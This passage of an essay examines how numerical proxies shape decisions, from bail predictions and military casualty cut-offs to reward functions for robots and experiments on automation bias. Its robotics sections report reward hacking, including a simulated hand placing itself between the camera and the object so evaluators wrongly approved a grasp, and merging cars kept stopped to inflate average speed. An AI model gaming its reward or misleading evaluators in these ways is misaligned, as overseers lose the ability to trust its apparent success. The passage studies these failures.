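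*Psychological AI*, an article on designing algorithms around findings from psychology, points out that the COMPAS risk score predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment, in which lay people had matched an algorithm, and got almost the same result under similar conditions. But algorithms beat people in the three other datasets they examined, and the gap was especially wide when participants did not learn straight away whether each answer was right. Judges do not learn straight away whether releasing someone was a mistake, so the version without feedback is closer to a courtroom. Algorithms also did better when both sides had more risk factors to work with, which counts against the idea that people only need more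 information.

Judges are also inconsistent. Mullainathan, who worked on the bail study, writes that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that the same judge's treatment of cases varies from day to day. Behavioural scientists call this variation *noise*. In the bail data, judges released many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones, which would have been hard to see without a risk estimate for each defendant. A model can therefore be useful for checking judges' decisions even if it isn't used to make them.

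### When nobody can check the answer

All these studies need an outcome that people agree on and that somebody later records. Crime after release comes close, although police records miss some crimes. Grades and faculty ratings are easy to record, but they measure only a small part of what a university wants from its students.

Dawes heard that objection often. He replied that he knew of no reason to expect experts to do relatively better on important long-term outcomes, and that people who thought they did had had 25 years to produce an example. This is a fair answer to anyone who claims experts have a proven advantage, but it doesn't show that formulas have one where no test is possible.

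He was willing to use formulas there anyway. Suppose a department wants students who will achieve what he calls "professional self-actualization". Nobody has defined this precisely or could assess it until at least 20 years after the degree. The department can still assume that ability and past accomplishment help, and add up test scores, grades and letters with equal weights. This is reasonable, but the evidence that the formula works comes from other outcomes.

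His main practical example is a 1974 dispute over whether the Denver police should switch to hollow-point bullets. The police said these were better at stopping someone from firing back. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that they caused far worse injuries. Each side argued for or against particular bullets and brought in ballistics experts. The researchers Hammond and Adelman separated the question of what mattered in a bullet from the question of how each bullet performed. They asked the policymakers the first question and arrived at three criteria: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury and the probability of harm to bystanders. Then they asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets on each.

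The policymakers could not agree on how much weight each of the three criteria should have, so Hammond and Adelman proposed equal weights. The bullet they found was better than the existing police bullet on all three, so any positive weights would have favoured it. The city council and all the other parties accepted it. The weights do matter when one bullet stops an attacker more reliably and another is less likely to kill him. Ballistics cannot settle that choice, and no later outcome will show which weights were correct.

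### Value capture

The policymakers in Denver knew what they cared about before they saw a score. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, is concerned with people whose idea of what matters changes because of the score. He describes value capture in three steps:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still taking shape. For example, someone wants to be healthy, meaning that she wants to feel good in her body and move with less awkwardness.
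2. She enters a setting, often an institution, that offers a simplified and usually numerical version of the value. She buys a Fitbit, a wristband that counts her steps.
3. The simplified version, exactly as she found it, comes to dominate her decisions in that part of life. She cancels dinner with friends because she is short of her daily steps.

Using a proxy is not in itself value capture. If she aims for a step count on ordinary days, but stops every few months to ask whether she feels any better, she is still acting on her fuller idea of health. She can change the target or throw the wristband away. Nguyen calls this controlled use. He contrasts it with application capture, in which she would still say that she cares about health but would judge how healthy a week has been only by her steps. Her stated values haven't changed, so the capture is easy to miss.

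Nguyen's argument that this does harm relies on the philosopher Elijah Millgram's account of how people improve their aims. They try out a goal, notice whether living by it leaves them interested or bored, and adjust it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he first tried to move up the standard scale of difficulty, which made him miserable. He then began looking for elegant climbs and trying to do them with control, and he came home restored. An institution designs its metric so that many people can record it reliably and add up the results, without knowing how well it suits any one climber. Someone who adopts the metric unchanged gives up the adjustments that would have made it fit.

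The harm can occur without anyone being tricked. People buy step counters because they want the motivation, and Nguyen accepts that the counters often work and that the trade-off can be worthwhile. He is undecided about whether value capture also violates a person's autonomy. He claims that people see the gain in efficiency more clearly than the loss of fit.

How often this happens is harder to establish. Nguyen's main evidence is a study of the *US News and World Report* law-school rankings by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the rankings, schools had different missions, such as legal research or serving a local community, and applicants had to think about which they wanted. Afterwards, most applicants aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them, and most schools reorganised themselves around the ranking formula. Nguyen treats the schools as a case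 of bad incentives, because they lost donations and applicants when their rank dropped. He regards the students as captured, which is more difficult to show because employers care about the rankings too, and a student who follows them may simply want a good job.

The United Nations published the Human Development Index, a ranking of countries by quality of life, alongside a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, governments became intensely interested in moving up the list, even though a better position brought no concrete reward. They may have wanted the prestige, but the episode suggests that a warning attached to a number may do little to limit its influence.

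### Proportionality in war

Proportionality is a rule of international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs how armies fight. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". That harm includes deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects. The wording comes from the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The treaty gives no formula for weighing a destroyed rocket launcher against a dead child, and the International Committee of the Red Cross accepts in its commentary that commanders have a fairly broad margin of judgement.

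That margin has limits. Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. The rule concerns expected harm, so the number of people who actually died doesn't settle whether the decision was lawful. A commander must also take feasible precautions. If waiting an hour would have let a family leave the building without losing any military advantage, the commander cannot excuse the strike by pointing out that only two civilians died.

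Dorsey (2025) argues in *Proportionality under Pressure* that decision support systems may turn this assessment into a calculation. Commanders need to make a qualitative judgement about particular circumstances, often under severe time pressure. Software supplies scores, lists and estimates much faster than people can, and commanders may come to rely on them instead of their own reasoning. Their decisions could then look justified by the algorithm but still break the law. Dorsey accepts that such systems can improve a commander's picture of the battlefield and sometimes help protect civilians. Armies tend to assume that a person will catch the software's errors, and the experiments on automation bias test this directly.

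Taylor Kate Woodcock goes further in *Human/Machine(-Learning) Interactions, Human Agency and the International Humanitarian Law Proportionality Standard* (2024), concluding that systems which claim to recommend whether an attack is proportionate are "not fit for purpose" because the way they produce their output differs substantively from legal reasoning. This difference wouldn't matter much in the bail study, because a model doesn't need to think like a judge if its predictions are accurate, and researchers can check them against later crimes. A proportionality assessment can't be checked this way. Its quality depends on the reasons behind it, so a system that reaches an answer without weighing those reasons offers little to evaluate.

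The law itself may have encouraged the use of numbers, however. Gunneflo and Noll (2023), in *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, argue that proportionality thinking and military AI both build on cost-benefit analysis and encourage people to quantify the world. If they are right, the rule was not purely qualitative before software arrived, since lawyers were already weighing costs against benefits. Even so, a cost-benefit calculation needs a common unit, and the law does not provide one for lives and military advantage.

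### From pacification scores to casualty cut-offs

Dorsey sees AI systems as the latest step in a longer movement towards relying on numbers in war. An important early case is the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the United States used in Vietnam to measure control of the countryside. It combined indicators such as enemy presence and government control. Many of the inputs were subjective, some people manipulated the data, and the results did not reflect actual conditions. Critics later used the term *McNamara fallacy*, after the wartime defence secretary Robert McNamara, for treating whatever cannot be counted as unimportant.

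Planners also began to estimate the civilian harm a strike would cause. These *collateral damage estimates* focused first on buildings and infrastructure, and later on deaths. After 2001 the United States expanded the tools. One program, nicknamed "Bugsplat", used imagery and other data to estimate the harm, while a reference table projected how many civilians were likely to be in an area. Such models often left out secondary explosions, such as those from stored ammunition, and the longer-term effects of damage to infrastructure such as water and power supplies. An estimate of three deaths might therefore be accurate for the blast alone but understate the total harm to civilians.

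The *non-combatant casualty cut-off value* is a threshold for these estimates, the largest number of expected civilian deaths that a commander may accept in a strike without higher-level approval. The United States reportedly introduced the metric in 2011, although reports of a limit of thirty in Operation Iraqi Freedom, which ended in 2010, suggest the practice is older. In the later campaign against Islamic State, the value varied with the type of target and the density of the area. It was sometimes zero, in which case any expected civilian death required higher-level approval. The Pentagon had dropped cut-off values from its doctrine by 2018.

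Geoffrey Corn, a scholar of the law of armed conflict, argues that cut-off values were meant to make a commander stop and send the more serious cases to a superior for a decision, not to determine how much civilian harm was lawful.

Suppose the cut-off is 10 civilian deaths. One planned strike would probably kill 2 civilians to hit an empty vehicle of little military use. Another would probably kill 15 but prevent an imminent attack that would kill hundreds. Only the second goes to a general, even though the first may well be excessive and the second may not be. On Corn's reading there is no contradiction, because the local commander still has to ask whether 2 deaths are excessive and ought to refuse the first strike.

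In practice, the commander may stop asking the legal question, because staff can report that a strike with an estimate of 9 deaths is "within limits", which sounds like an answer. The limit can also act as an *anchor*, a first figure that pulls later judgements towards it, so that 9 deaths seem few compared with 10, even if they might have seemed many compared with 0. Planners who want to avoid a delay have a reason to choose a weapon or an assumption that brings an estimate of 11 down to 10. Over time, people may stop looking for ways to avoid harm that is already below the limit. The limit can then become a standard of acceptable harm without any change to the written rule.

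Corn describes the rule's purpose, and the worry about anchoring concerns how people use it, so both could be right. The worry draws on general findings about human judgement. Testing it would require access to the targeting records and comparing similar strikes with and without a cut-off, or with different cut-offs. A low cut-off probably did restrain some commanders, and a value of zero would tend to anchor them towards caution. The danger is greatest when senior officers set a high limit in advance for many minor targets, because the limit then removes the review it was meant to trigger.

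### Separating the prediction from the verdict

Formulas may be good at predicting how many civilians a bomb will kill, which is one part of the decision to attack. Investigators can sometimes count the dead and check the prediction. Meehl's and Dawes's evidence gives some reason to use a statistical estimate, as long as the army compares its estimates with what happened and corrects them. If strikes estimated to kill 3 civilians kill 12 on average, an investigator can see the pattern from the written estimates. The investigator would have much less to check if commanders had kept only an impression of "low risk".

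Dorsey's argument is stronger on whether those deaths are excessive, but it does not show that commanders judge this well. Courtroom judges are inconsistent, and officers under fire probably are too. An army could test this without knowing the right answer by giving twenty officers the same file and counting how many approve the strike. The law leaves room for some disagreement. If ten approve and ten refuse, though, whether a family lives depends on which officer is on duty. A fixed threshold would remove this inconsistency, but all twenty officers might then make the same mistake.

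Nguyen's argument applies at an earlier stage, when people decide what they want. It gives an army reason to worry if officers begin to measure success by targets destroyed, or a court if the crime rate becomes the only thing anyone discusses. It isn't a reason for a hiker to distrust the distance on a map, or for a judge to distrust an accurate estimate of risk.

Bail decisions also require a value judgement. A model may estimate that a defendant has a 20% chance of committing a crime before trial, but someone still has to decide whether that risk justifies jailing a person whom no court has convicted. Kleinberg and colleagues found that a city could use the same predictions to reduce crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. The city would have to choose between these goals based on its values, because more data on defendants would not settle which is better.

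## Experiments with robots trained on measurable rewards

Before training a robot, an engineer has to define success as a calculation on measurable quantities. The usual training method is reinforcement learning. At each step the robot observes its surroundings and acts, and the calculation, called the reward function, returns a number. A training algorithm then adjusts the robot's policy, which determines how it chooses actions, to increase the total reward over a whole attempt. The reward is the only information the algorithm receives about the task.

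In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks whose reward is hard to specify. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, but no sensor can measure whether an egg is well scrambled. An engineer might reward pan temperature and spatula movement instead, but the robot could then get the full reward by stirring a hot, empty pan.

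A simulator makes rewards easier to measure because it stores the exact position of every object. But rewarding only the finished task often teaches a robot nothing, since an untrained robot almost never finishes it by accident. Engineers therefore add rewards for steps along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*, and each added reward is another proxy.

### A brick, a hand and a merging lane

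In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds, or 150 steps. When they rewarded only a finished stack, the arm learned nothing. They then gave rewards of 0.125 for having the fingers near the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it. They counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 cm above the table, which they described as possible only if the arm was holding it.

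In one version, the arm flipped the brick over because the reward used the wrong reference point on it. A point on the underside would have this effect, since flipping the brick raises that point. In another version, the arm held the brick and never stacked it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before gaining the stacking reward. With 100 steps left, holding on earns 25 points and stacking immediately earns 100. If a failed attempt earns nothing, trying to stack has a higher expected reward only when the arm succeeds more than a quarter of the time, which it does not do early in training.

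One fix added a reward that grew smoothly as the arm carried the brick towards the stacking site. Another started some attempts partway through a successful run, so that the arm often finished the stack by chance. A reward for the finished stack alone was then enough. The second fix seems better because it removes the intermediate proxies instead of correcting them, but it needs a person or an older program that can already do the task. The trained policies stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

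Christiano's team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, tried to avoid handwritten rewards. Their program showed a person two clips of a simulated robot, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was closer to the goal. A neural network learned a reward function from the answers. The underlying model assumes that if the network gives one clip a total reward of 2 and the other a total of 1, the person will prefer the first with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73%. The robot trained on the learned reward while the person continued comparing new clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. A reward that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip.

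The method failed on a grasping task. The robot placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object, and the evaluators approved. Although a person judged every comparison, the learned reward still measured how the scene looked from one camera. The researchers added thick white lines to help evaluators judge depth. This fixed the problem, but the lines would not reveal a fault such as a grip too weak to lift anything.

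*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) examined what happens as the learner becomes more capable. In one simulation, a neural network controlled some of the cars joining a highway from a ramp. The intended goal was mainly to keep commutes short, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp.

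A hypothetical example shows how stopping a merging car can raise the average speed while making the average journey longer. Twenty cars on the highway and one on the ramp each have 3 km to travel. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 drive at 25 metres per second and arrive after 120 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 drive at 30 metres per second and arrive after 100 seconds, and the average speed of all 21 cars rises to 28.6 metres per second. But if the stopped car is stuck for ten minutes, the average journey takes at least 124 seconds, and longer the more it waits. Rewarding shorter commute times directly would fix the problem in a simulator that records every journey, but a city with speed sensors only on the highway could not do that.

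Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards across four simulated settings, varying the size of the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks typically scored higher on the proxy, the faulty reward they were trained on. But for five of the nine proxies, the true reward, which measures what the designers wanted, fell as the networks grew. In four of those cases it fell suddenly at a certain size. Good behaviour from a small model is therefore weak evidence that a larger one trained on the same reward will behave well. The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the settings, so a positive correlation gave little assurance that a larger network would do better on the true reward.

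The five failures are not equally convincing. In one, a program that gave insulin to simulated diabetics reduced their risk of dangerously low blood sugar. It counts as a failure because the researchers defined the true reward as the cost of treatment, and the extra insulin cost more than it saved. Many patients would disagree with that definition. The three traffic failures don't depend on such a debatable definition.

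As a partial remedy, Pan's team tested detectors, which are programs that compare a new policy with a trusted one and flag suspicious differences. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would score 50%, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

### How many crashes a reward function accepts

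Engineers can find some faults in a reward function before training by calculating which outcomes it scores higher. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They reviewed 19 publications on self-driving cars and examined ten closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details. For nine of the ten, they could compare the scores for a car that stays parked and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher score.

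They also calculated how often a car could crash before its reward function scored driving below staying parked. Suppose a function gives 1 point per kilometre, nothing for staying parked and −20 for a crash. On a 10 km trip, success earns 10 points and a crash halfway earns 5 − 20 = −15. If p is the chance of success, driving and parking score the same on average when 10p − 15(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 0.6. At that rate, ten trips include six successes and four crashes over a total of 80 km, or one crash every 20 km. Driving scores higher than parking whenever crashes are rarer than that. With a penalty of only 4 points, even the halfway crash would earn 1 point, more than staying parked.

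None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimated such a driver would. One of the nine functions came from a racing game, and the estimate is rough because it multiplies the crash risk of sober teenagers by 37. But even if drunk teenagers crashed ten times as often as estimated, the strictest function would still allow a car to crash 200 times as often as they do.

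A designer might object that a heavy penalty for crashes teaches a car that can't yet drive well never to move. Knox's team accept the problem but suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually as the car improves. The results also describe how much crashing the rewards allow, and a trained car may crash less often than that. All eight research groups that explained their methods had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. A bad reward function may therefore go unnoticed until someone trains a car with it for longer or in a different place.

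### Scoring a car against a recording

Researchers also need scores to compare finished driving programs. In an *open-loop* test, the program sees a recorded drive and predicts the path the car should take. The score measures how far the predicted path is from the one the human driver took. The program never controls the car. In a *closed-loop* test, the program drives in a simulator and has to deal with the results of its own actions.

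Open-loop tests, which score a driving program against a recording of a human driver, are cheap and repeatable, but they have two built-in faults. The program loses points for a safe choice if it would have waited behind a parked van that the human overtook. The recording also keeps putting the car back where the human drove it, so the test doesn't show how the program's small errors would build up.

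*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared the two tests on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. Both scores run from 0 to 100. The open-loop score covers the next eight seconds of the path. The closed-loop score covers collisions, progress, speed limits and comfort. In the closed-loop column below, the surrounding cars react to the program.

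| Program | Method | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned from the route's centreline and the car's own motion | 86 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | Learned, using a detailed map | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned, using a picture-like grid | 64 | 72 |
| IDM | A decades-old rule for following the car ahead | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | IDM with 15 candidate paths tested in simulation | 42 | 92 |
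| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed with a learned correction to the distant part of the path | 84 | 92 |
| Replay of the human drive | None | 100 | 80 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any program, although it received no information about other vehicles. In one of the paper's examples, its small errors accumulated as it drove until it left the road. IDM often lost open-loop points for choosing a different lane from the human driver's, but it stayed on the road.

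PDM-Hybrid is the clearest evidence that the open-loop score can rise without better driving. The simulated car's controller uses only the first two seconds of a planned path, so Dauner and colleagues applied the learned correction only to the path after those two seconds. The open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84, while the car drove exactly as before. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which averaged open-loop and closed-loop scores. The team reported that the correction had not changed the driving and advised against using open-loop scores as the main measure of a planner.

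Newer open-loop scores are better at predicting closed-loop driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark that also scores safety and progress, with results on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive. The rank correlation was 0.90, but the comparison covered only eight methods, and the two benchmarks ranked some pairs in a different order. NAVSIM's collision measure alone had a correlation of only 0.45. Very cautious programs did well on NAVSIM but lost closed-loop points for driving too slowly. *DriveE2E* (2025) found that with harder and more varied scenes, the program with the largest open-loop error also drove worst in closed-loop testing, but the order of two stronger programs differed between the tests. Open-loop scores can therefore rule out bad programs, but they are less reliable for choosing between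 good ones. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting at least one test of each kind.

### Vision-language models as judges

A real robot has no simulator to detect whether it has opened a drawer, so people have had to watch and label its attempts or write a reward function by hand. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to automate this work with vision-language models, neural networks that process images and text together. The model takes a video of the attempt and the robot's instruction, and outputs either a score or a label for success or failure.

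Models that accurately judge robots' performance from video would save a great deal of labour. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested 22 models on 2,831 videos of 14 kinds of robot and found that none did well across all the tasks. They then trained two smaller models, which came first and fourth in their ranking. Real robots trained with the larger one as the judge succeeded more often than those trained with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, and came much closer to the results of training on human labels.

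False positives are the main danger because training reinforces the behaviour that triggers them. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot had to assemble a nut. The model scoring it often registered success too early, and the rewards rose throughout training although the robot never completed the task. *VLAW* (2026) also found that a model asked for a plain yes or no accepted too many failed attempts as successes. In a check against 40 attempts that the researchers had labelled by hand, counting an attempt as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the false positives. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports another source of error, which is that paraphrasing an instruction can change the reward for the same movement.

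Lee and colleagues argue that developers can judge a reward model by its accuracy on stored videos. In their experiments on three simulated tasks, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the robot's final performance. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this check can miss a serious fault. Its experiments used Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight video frames, to train a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Before this training, the arm opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts and failed by opening the wrong one in 14.1%. Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own record of the task raised them by 13.9 and 1.6. RoboReward-8B, the larger of Lee's two models, had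 much the same fault.

A developer who looked only at accuracy and the success rate would have missed how poorly Robometer detected wrong-drawer failures. Robometer gave a random success a higher score than a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong drawer, barely better than guessing. The overall figure was higher because wrong drawers made up only about 17% of the failures, and most of the others were attempts that achieved very little and were easy to mark down. On a related set of attempts, Robometer's success test passed 89% of wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of real successes.

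Luo's team explain that success and opening the wrong drawer both became more common because both score higher than achieving nothing, even though the wrong drawer never scores higher than success. Training with a penalty for straying from the original policy weights each outcome's original frequency by an exponential function of its reward. In a simplified version, 17% of attempts succeed, 14% open the wrong drawer and 69% achieve nothing. If the first two outcomes score 0.6, the third scores 0.1 and the weight is e raised to twice the score, the shares become about 30%, 25% and 45%.

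They used this explanation to predict results before training. In a second task, the arm had to stack one cube while ignoring another, and they predicted in which of three arrangements Robometer training would make performance worse. Stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two. To fix the problem, they edited each video to put every object the instruction did not mention back in its original place, then had Robometer score it again. In the edited video, an arm that had opened the wrong drawer appeared to have done nothing.

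They also ran the policies trained in simulation on a real arm, with 120 trials in each row:

| Reward used in training | Right drawer | Failed by opening the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of the task | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on the edited videos | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The second and third rows differ by 14.2 points in wrong drawers opened, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. Both of Luo and colleagues' tasks place a likely wrong choice beside the right object, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. The editing is also easiest in a simulator, which can redraw a scene with any object moved. In a kitchen with many drawers, a robot that opens the right one more often may also open more wrong ones.

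### From the laboratory to the road

Simulated tests usually give the robot information it would lack outside simulation. Popov's arm received the exact positions of both bricks. In early work, policies that used raw images grasped successfully about 80% of the time, compared with 99.2% for policies that had the positions. The nuPlan programs received detailed maps and detected other vehicles without error. Replayed cars ignored the program's car and so behaved too aggressively, while reactive cars were unrealistically passive. The replayed human drive scored only 80 out of 100 when other cars reacted, so the closed-loop score is an imperfect proxy for good driving.

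The tests are also far too short to measure rare accidents. Dauner's main comparison used 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds, or about 4.7 hours of driving. At the top speed in the data, about 15 metres per second, that is at most about 250 km. A car that crashed once every 100,000 km would probably complete the test without crashing. A robot arm that never fails in 120 trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 2.5%, and that limit applies only if later tasks resemble those in the trials. Dauner's team had not specifically tested their programs in unfamiliar towns or on new kinds of scenario.

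Road tests avoid some of these problems, but their results still depend on what the tester counts. California requires companies to report how far their cars travel between disengagements, when the automated system switches off or the safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that taking over often prevents a collision. A company could therefore improve its figure by telling its drivers to wait longer before intervening, which would make the tests more dangerous.

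## Experiments on people who are shown a machine's recommendation

A safety driver in a test car has to notice that the software is about to make a mistake and take over in time. Analysts, doctors and recruiters who use decision support systems have a similar job, often with fewer clues, because a wrong recommendation on a screen can look exactly like a right one. Researchers test how well people do this by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and recording when they follow it.

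Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A person who acts on a wrong recommendation makes an *error of commission*. A person who fails to act because the machine gave no alert makes an *error of omission*. For example, an analyst might use software that scans drone footage and marks both rocket launchers and civilians. If the software marks a water tanker as a launcher, the analyst makes an error of commission by reporting it as one even though its hoses are clearly visible. The analyst makes an error of omission if the software misses a family standing beside a real launcher and the analyst doesn't look for them.

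People can also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgement. Following advice is not an error in itself. Suppose an analyst is right 65% of the time and knows that the software is right 80% of the time. If there are two possible answers and the analyst and the software make mistakes independently, the software is right in about 68% of their disagreements, so the analyst should usually follow it. An experiment on automation bias therefore has to establish what participants could have known about the advice.

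### A robot in a smoke-filled corridor

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire to see whether people would follow a robot that had already made mistakes. The news release *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* from Georgia Tech, the researchers' university, describes the set-up. The team recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, who did not know the study's purpose. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each volunteer to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

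The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, including the half who had just seen it get lost. Some volunteers followed it even after an experimenter told them it had broken down.

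This is weaker evidence of automation bias than it first appears, because the robot did point to an exit, and a robot that can't find a meeting room may still be able to direct people out. The sample was also small, and thirteen out of thirteen is consistent with a true rate as low as about 80%. The results were more informative when the robot made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Some people stopped following it, but others still went where it pointed, towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

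*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* uses the share of people who follow a robot as a measure of their trust in it, but people can also follow for other reasons. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers considered that the volunteers may have known they were in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the experiment.

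The smoke seems to have mattered, however. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suspect that participants under time pressure came to see the robot as an authority figure. If so, experiments in calm conditions may underestimate how readily people follow a machine in a crisis.

### Simulated drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments at a desk but tried to make the stakes feel real. They showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. They also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe choice.

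In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each. Each image was marked with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. They never learned whether they had been right. The robot introduced itself as fallible, but nobody told participants that its advice was random.

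| | 135 students, in the laboratory | 423 US adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The decision to fire followed much the same pattern. When the robot disagreed, participants went against their first identification in 61.9% of cases in the laboratory and 66.7% online. Accuracy fell by roughly 20 percentage points in these trials. The loss over all 12 trials was about half that, because people almost never changed an answer the robot had agreed with.

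The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than the same robot projected on a wall. In the online experiment, people changed their answer in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% of those with a machine that gave its verdict in a text box, so the social pressure of a talking face can't explain most of the effect. Participants were more likely to change their answer when they were less confident and when they thought the robot was intelligent.

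Participants would have found it hard to tell that the robot's answers were random, although Holbrook's team argue that people might reasonably have ignored a robot that disagreed half the time. Someone who is right 65% of the time would disagree with an 80%-accurate robot in about 41% of trials, or five times in 12. The random robot disagreed six times. Online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and anyone who believes that should change their answer when it disagrees. Their mistake was to assume without evidence that the robot was competent, and new users of a system supplied by their employer could realistically do the same.

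In a mildly reassuring result, people who first identified civilians were less willing to change their answer than people who first identified enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be less persuaded by bad advice to attack than by bad advice to hold fire.

### Experience with AI, and West Point cadets

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it more sensibly. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice, randomly correct or incorrect, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

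Participants changed 23% of their answers after advice. This figure includes cases where the advice agreed with them, so it can't be compared with the rates in Holbrook's experiments. Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's AI background, based on knowledge, familiarity and experience. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the lowest score, peaked at 25% near the middle, and fell to 16% for those with the highest. They think this is because people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it, while people who know more also know its limits.

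The curve alone doesn't establish this, because it counts good and bad changes together. Another result offers some support. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of AI-related changes that were correct rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. But the researchers could not assign background at random, so education or general ability might explain part of the pattern. There were also few people at the top of the scale, as only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

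Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. On the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft themselves, cadets wrongly switched to the AI's answer in 3.9% of trials and the survey group in 9.0%. These percentages include trials with correct advice. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI.

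The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that people underuse AI more often than they overuse it. This comparison looks unreliable because the trials counted seem to include some where correct advice matched a cadet's correct first answer, and a cadet who kept that answer had not rejected the advice. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, close to the 519 or so expected if every easier round with AI advice was counted (236 cadets with five easier rounds each, 44% of them with AI advice).

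The finding that cadets switched wrongly less often is more secure, though its cause is unclear. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, but it also selects them, and they took the survey three years after the public did. The cadets who took part volunteered in return for a small amount of course credit. The design could detect only errors of commission, because participants could revise an answer only if they had received advice.

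### When a person makes the machine worse

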